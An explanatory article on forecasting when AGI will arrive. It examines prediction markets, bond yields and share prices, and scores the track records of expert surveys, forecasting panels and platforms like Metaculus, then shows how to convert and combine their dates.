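The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An employee who knows a model's release date can profit by trading against people who are guessing. Her trades make the price more accurate, but outsiders who keep losing to her may stop trading.

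Kalshi's any-company contract bans trading by anyone with important non-public information about the event and by employees of its listed sources. Those sources include Axios, Reuters and "Company", so the ban seems to cover reporters at the two news outlets and the staff of whichever firm makes the announcement. Such bans may be hard to enforce, especially on Polymarket, where many traders are identified only by a string of characters.

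AGI contracts carry an additional risk because an insider can sometimes cause the payout. A senior OpenAI executive could settle these contracts with a single statement, while nobody at Nvidia could do the same for a contract on which company is the world's most valuable.

On the earlier assumptions, an insider who spent $525 on Polymarket's contract would make a profit of about $2,600 if OpenAI announced AGI. For now, that is too little to tempt many people at a leading lab to risk their jobs, so even if staff know something useful, the price probably doesn't reflect it.

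### Short questions with clear answers

Prediction markets are much better suited to questions such as which model will lead a ranking next week. The Information reported that traders had bet nearly $10 million on the timing or details of a single OpenAI release. On 11 June 2026, Struct listed $1.82 million in volume on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month, over 20 times the total for the AGI contract. Even a contract on whether GPT-5.6 would be out by 15 June had drawn $225,000.

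These contracts can have precise rules. The outcome of one Kalshi contract depends on the overall scores in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time each day and ignores any revisions made after the contract expires. Anyone can see which model is at the top, even if they disagree about whether it is the best.

Waiting four days also costs traders only about a twentieth of a cent per dollar in lost interest, at 4% a year, so even a small mistake in the price is worth correcting. Traders soon get their money back and find out whether they were right, and those who keep losing have less to bet with next time.

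Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 drew 1,000 traders and $358,000, and the last "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent. OpenAI made no such announcement that year, but this result gave traders very little information about whether it would make one by 2030.

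## Do bond and share prices give a better market forecast?

A trader could probably have moved Polymarket's AGI contract by ten percentage points with one or two thousand dollars. The same sum could not move the price of US government debt, which is nearly as large as the American economy. Investors have a strong reason to price these bonds carefully, which includes considering AI if it is about to transform the economy. But they don't buy government bonds to forecast AI, so inferring a forecast from bond prices requires a theory of how expectations about AI affect those prices.

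### Why expecting riches should raise interest rates

Suppose Nadia expects AI to make her ten times richer within a decade. She has little reason to save now, because an extra $1,000 will mean much less to her later. If she instead expects AI to kill everyone, she has no reason to save either. When enough people think like Nadia, they save less and borrowers have to offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that long-term interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives.

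Their argument is about the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. It can be read fairly directly from the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the simplest version of the theory,

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the risk of dying before the money arrives), g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to consume much more in some years than in others. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 1%, the real rate is 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With the same ρ and σ, growth of 30% would give a real rate of 31%.

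They also tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates, using forecasts for up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth never accounted for more than about 10% of the changes in rates.

### A 20% chance of explosive growth

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain. Suppose instead that a bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years, and that there is an 80% chance that growth stays at 1% a year throughout and a 20% chance that after ten years it jumps to 30% a year.

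In the fast case, people would be about 210 times richer when the bond pays out. If σ is 1, an extra dollar would then matter 1/210 as much to them as it does today. Buyers would therefore value the bond almost entirely for the other 80% of cases, and pay about 20% less for it. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the yield by

−ln(0.8)/30 ≈ 0.0074, or 0.74 percentage points a year

The yield would rise from 2% to about 2.7%. A 20% chance of extinction would have the same effect, since nobody would be left to spend the money. If buyers were certain of the fast case, the yield would be about 20%.

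Halperin gave the actual 30-year real yield as 2.75% in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but not outside historical norms. It is tempting to conclude that the bond market gives transformative AI a 20% chance. However, the answer depends on what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody can observe:

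| Assumed yield without AI | Points left for AI to explain | Implied chance of explosive growth or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.25 | 31% |
| 2.0% | 0.75 | 20% |
| 2.5% | 0.25 | 7% |

Bond prices are clearly inconsistent with near-certainty that AI will bring explosive growth by the 2030s, but they may be consistent with a one-in-five chance. Even LEAP's forecast, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, would add at most about 1.7 points to the yield, and only if AGI always led to explosive growth or extinction.

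Halperin thinks current yields show that investors don't confidently expect 30% growth within the next five or ten years, and perhaps not within the next 20. He also says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect, though growth at that rate would still be astounding for the American economy.

Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths could in principle help show when traders expect explosive growth. If traders saw a 5% chance of it happening early enough to affect a 10-year bond, and a 40% chance for a 30-year bond, the yields would rise by about 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. But investors also demand extra yield for the risk of holding longer bonds, and that extra changes over time, so a change in the gap between the two yields might not reflect expectations about growth.

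### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases, whereas the theory predicts that good news about AI should push them up. The paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. From six weeks before a release to six weeks after, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model.

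The researchers judged whether each release was good news by how Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group, while the changes around the second were small enough to be chance. The Metaculus date is a crude guide because it depends heavily on robotics and can move when users reaffirm old forecasts. But random errors in sorting the releases would tend to hide a difference between the two groups rather than create one.

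Andrews and Farboodi also compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time when counting 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% of the time when counting 30. The 30-day result is hard to interpret because the companies released so many models in 2025 that every trading day that year fell within 30 trading days of a release.

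The size of the effect is uncertain too. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used 26 of these release dates but counted only three days around each. Their estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, or about 0.01 points per release. A three-day window misses any news that leaked earlier, but extending it to twelve weeks brings in a lot of news unrelated to AI.

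In the standard theory, good news lowers yields only if it makes investors expect slower growth, feel more uncertain about growth, or see less chance of extinction or of such abundance that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi find little role for uncertainty. If growth expectations explain the whole fall in yields, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also say the model's assumptions are implausible.

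They also discuss explanations in which investors expect faster growth and yields still fall. In one, most of the gains go to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. In Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The economist Scott Sumner doubts such models because he finds their assumptions about income distribution implausible. Yields could also fall if AI mainly enriches wealthy people, who save more of what they gain.

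In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) question whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price.

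Whether a model is open or closed may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that bond investors react to AI news, but an ordinary boom with unequal gains could produce the same fall in yields. As long as economists disagree about whether good AI news should raise or lower yields, nobody can use yields to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

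### What is money worth after transformative AI?

The worked example assumed that an extra dollar would mean almost nothing to someone 210 times richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that this depends on the kind of economic growth. People might soon have as much as they wanted if AI only made more of today's goods, but an extra dollar could still matter a great deal if AI also produced an expensive treatment that added decades to their lives.

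Chow and colleagues accept that a steady supply of valuable new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link would also break if people cared only about how their consumption compared with other people's, because growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave no one feeling richer. A risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

Money could even matter more after transformative AI than before. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards. In this model, interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives, the opposite of Maresca's later result. According to Blockworks, he sees the two papers as the extremes of the theoretical range. Someone who wants a forecast from bond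 yields has to choose between such models first, and the yields alone don't show which model is right.

### Could someone profit by correcting the market?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued online in January 2023 that, given low long-term interest rates, either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets were wrong, traders who knew better should have been able to make money.

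Suppose Viktor thinks 30-year real yields are two percentage points too low. He can borrow bonds like the one in the example, sell them, and buy them back later. If yields rise by two points soon afterwards, the bonds lose about 45% of their value, and he keeps most of the difference. He only has to wait for other traders to agree with him, not for transformative AI to arrive.

But other investors may not agree with Viktor until AI is already transforming the economy, when he will be rich anyway and have less use for the profit. If AI kills everyone, he won't collect it. In the meantime he has to pay to borrow the bonds, and a fall in yields could force him to close the trade at a loss. Few investors can hold a losing position for ten years, so a small number of believers might not correct prices in a market this large even if they were right.

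Most bond traders may also never have seriously considered 30% growth. Chow and colleagues point out that ordinary savers don't need to foresee it as long as traders in financial markets do. The fall in yields around model releases suggests that traders follow AI, but it doesn't show that they have worked out what a thirtyfold increase in growth would do to a 30-year bond.

### Everything else that moves interest rates

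Many estimates of the American natural rate have risen by about one point since 2020. To find out why, Christensen and Rudebusch examined 52 events that gave investors news about government budgets, such as election results and official cost estimates. Small rises in rates around these events accounted for about 20% of the increase. AI releases and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Economists can't confidently attribute 0.74 points to AI if they can't explain a one-point rise that has already happened.

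Chow and colleagues reply that the effect of transformative AI would be large enough to outweigh all other influences. That is true if traders are nearly certain it is coming, but if they see only a 20% chance, its effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in government debt, retirement saving and trade.

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. Halperin notes that AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, including about $27 billion in a single bond issue by Meta, and thinks this is probably pushing rates up already. Federal Reserve officials disagree about AI's overall effect on rates. Governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate partly because of higher productivity, while the chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold inflation down, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

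Bond investors may not expect even an ordinary productivity boom to last. During the boom that began in the mid-1990s, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%. Judging by that experience, Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, real rates are now lower than they would be if AI were about to produce a sustained boom.

### Share prices and capital spending

The high share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret as a forecast than bond yields are, though they look more direct. Extinction would make shares worthless, so a rising fear of it would push prices down while hopes of rapid growth pushed them up. A company could also build transformative AI but keep little of the profit, because competitors copied it or a government took it over. And the winner might not be on the stock market yet.

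Faster growth doesn't guarantee higher share prices. If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return of r, its shares are worth next year's dividend divided by (r − g). With growth of 2% and a required return of 6%, the shares are worth 25 times next year's dividend. If AI raises growth to 4% but also raises interest rates, so that investors require 9%, they are worth only 20 times next year's dividend.

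Share prices haven't reacted consistently to AI releases either. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several leading labs, mostly moved no differently around release dates than around random ones.

A share price also combines the size of future profits with their timing. Suppose investors require 8% a year and value a company at $2 trillion, the top of the range that press reports gave for Anthropic. Constant profits of $160 billion a year, starting next year, would justify that price, and so would no profits for ten years followed by about $345 billion a year. The same price could therefore reflect an expectation that the company will soon profit from good coding tools or that it will build AGI in the 2030s.

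Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more useful inputs to AI forecasts because the people investing risk their own money. Andrews and Farboodi summarize an economic model by Wachter and Wachter in which the level of AI spending implies high expected growth, with large uncertainty. But the model also uses the industry's forecasts, so its results partly reflect what company leaders already say.

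Much of the spending on data centres, like Anthropic's cloud contracts, could pay off without transformative AI. Halperin thinks AI could plausibly bring something like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, with fast growth and large profits for AI companies, but nothing near 30% growth in the next five years. The spending could also be a mistake even if transformative AI arrives, because chips that are obsolete by 2032 won't earn much from a breakthrough in 2040.

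## How accurate have surveys, panels and platforms been so far?

Surveys, panels and platforms produce written predictions that can be scored, unlike bond prices, which don't name a date. None of the forecasters' median dates for AGI has arrived, but many of their narrower questions now have answers. On those questions, they have mostly underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. Their record on AI's economic effects is shorter and more mixed.

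### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Besides HLMI and full automation of labour, AI Impacts asks researchers about 39 narrower tasks. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, even if the lab would choose not to. Many of the tasks date from the 2016 round, so the dates in some early forecasts have now passed.

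| Task | Round | Even-odds date | What happened | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | Small |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2023 | Too early |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2016 | About 2024 | GPT-4 could do it by March 2023 | At least 1 year too late |
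| The same Python task | 2022 | About 2027 | GPT-4 could do it by March 2023 | At least 4 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | About 2026 | GPT-4 could do it by March 2023 | At least 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported a near-perfect score for one of its models in late 2025 | About 25 years too late |

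The 2022 Python forecast was less accurate than it appears. Researchers put the task about five years away, but by the survey's definition it was already feasible, since OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after the round closed on 3 August.

The survey's method explains some of the five-year error, but it can hardly explain all of it. The fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined date always falls after that day, even for tasks AI can already do. The survey team also kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not it thought AI had since managed it.

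Forecasts for other tasks are hard to score. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best *StarCraft II* players by about 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but the survey required a system that plays from video of the screen, and AlphaStar received its data directly from the game. A lab might also be able to build a system that does a task but never try.

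Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers moved their dates earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. They moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier. If researchers based their HLMI dates on tasks like these, the two shifts would probably be closer in size.

### Test scores and the mathematical olympiad

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI's performance on hard tests: MATH (competition problems), the multiple-choice exam MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

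| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave the outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did, but they also put each one below 50%. Progress in large language models drove all four results, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss on every test. The four misses are therefore weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

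The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected more from technology in general. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule gives a date for AGI.

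### Several sources on the same two tests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared several groups' forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In 2021 he had commissioned forecasts from the forecasting platform Hypermind, whose forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%. Nearly all of the rise came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

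*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) covers the next round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, and the results fell within the expected ranges of both. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside its forecast.

The XPT had asked about 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt needed a substitute for the outcome. Each XPT group had named a score that it thought the best model had only a 5% chance of exceeding in 2024. He looked up what chance Metaculus users gave in August 2023, with an extra year of information:

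| Chance of exceeding the group's "5%" score | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Experts | 15% | 30% |

Steinhardt's final ranking put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because it covers only two tests, Steinhardt was judging himself, and he used one competitor's forecasts to score two of the others. But the XPT results published later also show that the experts beat the superforecasters on both tests.

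*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Steinhardt for the claim that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. That was his impression in 2022, based on informal conversations, but he reversed it in the 2023 post. He guesses that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and have some money at stake, though experts who volunteer forecasts may also be more accurate than other experts.

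Some of the best-informed people skip questions in these contests. One person who took part in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. The middle half of the community's forecast in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* ran from about 71% to 80%, but the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%.

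### LEAP's first misses

In late 2025 LEAP asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks after the survey closed on 20 December, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

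The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the article that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median forecast was about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one model would do so by luck is higher when several companies' models take the test. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the improvement was smaller than a jump from one to five suggests.

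LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 also look too low on the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. METR's figure in May was already 3 hours 6 minutes, above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

The experts' forecast looks like a continuation of the old trend, since a rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours in December is a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. METR had tested the model behind the new figure in March, before the survey opened, so the 1.5-hour starting point was already out of date. The panel's forecast could easily have been too low even if the experts correctly judged how fast AI was improving.

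People close to the measurements also underestimate AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member found their forecasts for software engineering in 2026 "much too conservative" only a month after making them.

### Metaculus on AI and on everything else

The community prediction on Metaculus has a worse Brier score on AI questions than on all questions together. Metaculus staff examined the AI score in 2023, using 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numerical answers. They scored the numerical questions by averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off, so lower is again better:

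| AI questions only | Yes-or-no | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Forecast that gives more weight to users with good records | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Answer that assumes no knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A worse Brier score can reflect harder questions rather than worse calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.21 at 70%. If AI questions are harder, even an ideal forecaster will give more probabilities near 50% and score worse.

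In the staff's simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts on the 64 questions still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. The score does show that Metaculus users are less able to predict which AI events will happen than which events will happen in general.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on effects?

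A Metaculus tournament with prize money gives some support to the idea that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly it changes the world. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasts of test scores were too low, while forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers were too high. Forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly too high, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

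Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI's influence. The computing questions were mostly about a list of supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over a few months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

A newer survey points the other way on money. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people on what would happen by the end of 2025:

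| | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
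| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI test results much more accurately than the XPT's participants had. They were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were also unusually bullish, with half of them expecting HLMI by 2030, yet their revenue forecast was only about half the true figure.

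Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

So forecasters have not consistently been too optimistic about economic effects. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and they may pay for it long before it makes them more productive. The overestimate of public concern fits the original suspicion better. Some of the people with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list of national worries, and in 2025 that mostly didn't happen.

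There is stronger evidence that people forecast test scores too low, at least when they don't already expect rapid progress. One likely reason is that organisers prefer to ask about tests that current models fail, because a test that models have mastered leaves nothing to forecast. Scores on a new test often stay low for a while and then climb steeply, as scores on MATH did with Minerva, so someone who extends the flat part of the curve will guess far too low. This is a reason to adjust forecasts of test scores upward, but it doesn't establish how far to move a date for AGI.

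### Is AGI always twenty years away?

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected much older forecasts, including 95 predicted dates for human-level AI made from 1950 onward. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. If people in every decade choose that range, their dates reflect habit more than evidence. A prediction of 20 years is close enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

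The dataset has only 95 predicted dates from six decades, and the forecasters didn't all mean the same thing by AI. Striking predictions are also more likely to survive in print than dull ones. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but they later agreed with AI Impacts that this result came from a spreadsheet error.

Recent forecasts have not repeated the old habit of placing advanced AI a fixed number of years away. If they had, the predicted dates would have moved later by about a year every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024. Metaculus's median for the first general AI system was about 18 years away in October 2022 and about six in July 2026.

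The latest HLMI date falls in the 15-to-25-year range, as does LEAP's median of 2050. That may be a coincidence, because a forecast wait that keeps shrinking from 45 years has to pass through that range. Later survey rounds will help settle this. If researchers in 2034 say that HLMI is 18 years away, Armstrong and Sotala's pattern will look right.

### How far does a one-year record reach?

Forecasters who agree about next year can still disagree by decades about AGI. Suppose AI can now complete software tasks that take a person four hours, and Rosa and Stefan both expect that length to double every seven months. Both will predict that it reaches about 13 hours in a year, so they will get the same score. But Rosa thinks AGI requires the ability to complete tasks that take a person a month, which is about three years away at that pace. Stefan thinks it requires the ability to complete ten-year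 projects, which is about seven years away. Tessa makes the same prediction for next year but expects AGI in 2060, because she thinks performance on tidy software tasks is a poor guide to performance in most jobs.

An error in the pace matters much less here. If the length really doubles every six months, Rosa's date is about five months too late and Stefan's is about a year too late. The larger uncertainties are which ability would count as AGI and whether the trend will last, and a one-year forecast doesn't test either of them.

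Real forecasters disagree in the same way as Rosa and Tessa. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who helped write the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree greatly about how much we can learn from test scores about progress toward AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

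Even when forecasters do disagree about the near future, scores separate them slowly. Suppose Rosa gives each of ten events a 60% chance, Stefan gives each 50%, and eight of them happen. If the events are independent, the results favour Rosa by a factor of

(0.6/0.5)⁸ × (0.4/0.5)² ≈ 2.8

Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now think there is about a 73% chance that Rosa's probabilities are better. If all ten events depend on the same few models and carry only as much information as two independent events, the factor in her favor drops to about 1.2 and the probability drops to 55%.

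In the tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than forecasts within one year, which is slightly reassuring. But two years is a small part of the 24 years between LEAP's survey and its median date for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the tournament. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so both groups will have forecast poorly if he has, and there will be little difference in their accuracy if he hasn't.

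## How can forecasts from different sources be compared and combined?

No group's record on short-term questions is good enough to justify relying on its AGI date alone. But readers have to convert forecasts to the same terms before combining them, because an average of 2030 and 2098 is meaningless if the two dates refer to different events.

The table lists the latest forecast from each source, in order of median date. The AI Impacts dates come from Portfolio, the LEAP dates from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Cybernews poll from Playtech. The 25% date for Metaculus is a February 2026 reading from 80,000 Hours. The table leaves out bond and share prices because they don't give a date.

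| Forecast | Asked | What has to happen | Condition | 25% | 50% | Main bias and likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2025, reaffirmed January 2026 | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | None | Not given | End of the decade | Believers in early AGI run AI labs (too early) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | None | End of 2027 | Late 2030, by extrapolation | A false claim would count (too early) |
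| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None | Not given | 2029–2031, for the median respondent | Loose definition, small sample (probably too early) |
| Metaculus, first general AI | July 2026 | One system can pass four tests, including assembling a model car | None | 2029 | October 2032 | Users are unusually interested in AI (too early) |
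| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | Not given | 2042 | Old answers (too late) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | Not given | 2047 | Possible reluctance to expect dramatic change (too late) |
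| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same as above | It happens before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | Low forecasts of recent AI progress (too late) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | None | Not given | 2098 | Earlier questions draw attention to the hardest jobs (too late) |

### Converting the forecasts

LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. To remove that assumption, multiply the chance that it arrives this century by the chance that it arrives by a given year if it does:

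P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The unconditional median is the year in which this product reaches 50%, which requires a conditional probability of 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts 62.5% at about 2057. The same method moves their 25% date from 2039 to about 2042. If the superforecasters' forecast has a similar shape, their median moves from 2047 to the mid-2050s.

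These are approximations, because the 80% and 2050 figures are medians of answers to separate questions. The panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The AI Impacts date for when AI can do every task is instead conditional on nothing seriously disrupting science. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a war or other disaster stopping AI research before 2042 should lower the 50% probability for that year to 45% (0.9 × 0.5).

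The percentages in the Cybernews poll are shares of respondents, not probabilities of AGI. About 47% of respondents said that AGI already exists or will exist within two years. This doesn't mean the group gives AGI a 47% chance by October 2028, because a respondent who expects AGI in four years may still see a 30% chance of it within two.

When an executive says AI "could" reach a milestone by a given year, a reader can replace the word with a low and then a high probability, say 10% and 50%, and see whether their decision would change. If it wouldn't, they don't need to know what the executive meant.

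A rough rule for company leaders' short-term forecasts is that the wait could be up to three times as long as they say. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that readers would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take between six and 18. In January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work, so the rule gives a range from July 2026 to January 2029.

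The rule is much less useful for forecasts of AGI itself. Applying it to Hassabis's forecast of 2030 would give a range of 2030 to 2040, and 18 months of evidence isn't enough to show whether a five-year forecast needs the same adjustment as a six-month one.

**An announcement contract.** To get from the price to a probability of AGI, a reader has to supply two other probabilities. Let a be the chance that a company announces AGI if it has built it, and f the chance of a false announcement if it hasn't. Then

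P(AGI) = (price − f) / (a − f)

For Lena and Omar, the two traders who both thought 44 cents was a fair price, this calculation gives AGI probabilities of 60% and 10%, respectively. If Lena raised only her chance of a false claim, from 5% to 20%, her probability of AGI at the same price would fall from 60% to 48%. Because the same price can fit such different beliefs about AGI, it is better to leave it out of any average and use it only as a forecast of announcements.

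The researchers' median date of 2042 comes from a survey that is nearly two years old, and it needs two corrections in opposite directions. Machines still can't do every task, which rules out the earliest dates and moves the median perhaps a year or two later. But AI has also improved a great deal since December 2024, and if the researchers had kept moving their date earlier at the pace of the last two survey rounds, it would now be about 2034. The range from 2034 to 2042 is a better guess at their present view than either date alone.

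It also helps to compare the chances that sources give for the same year. LEAP publishes a probability for 2039, so a comparison for that year requires little guesswork. Its experts give about a 20% chance of AGI by then. The AI Impacts researchers gave a chance of slightly under 50% for machines that can do every task, while Hassabis and Metaculus users give more than 50% for AGI as they each define it.

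### Different definitions or different beliefs?

The medians in the table run from 2030 to 2098, a range of 68 years. AI Impacts asked people from the same pool about either every task or every occupation, and the answers to the two questions were 56 years apart. The wording of the question could therefore explain about four-fifths of the range.

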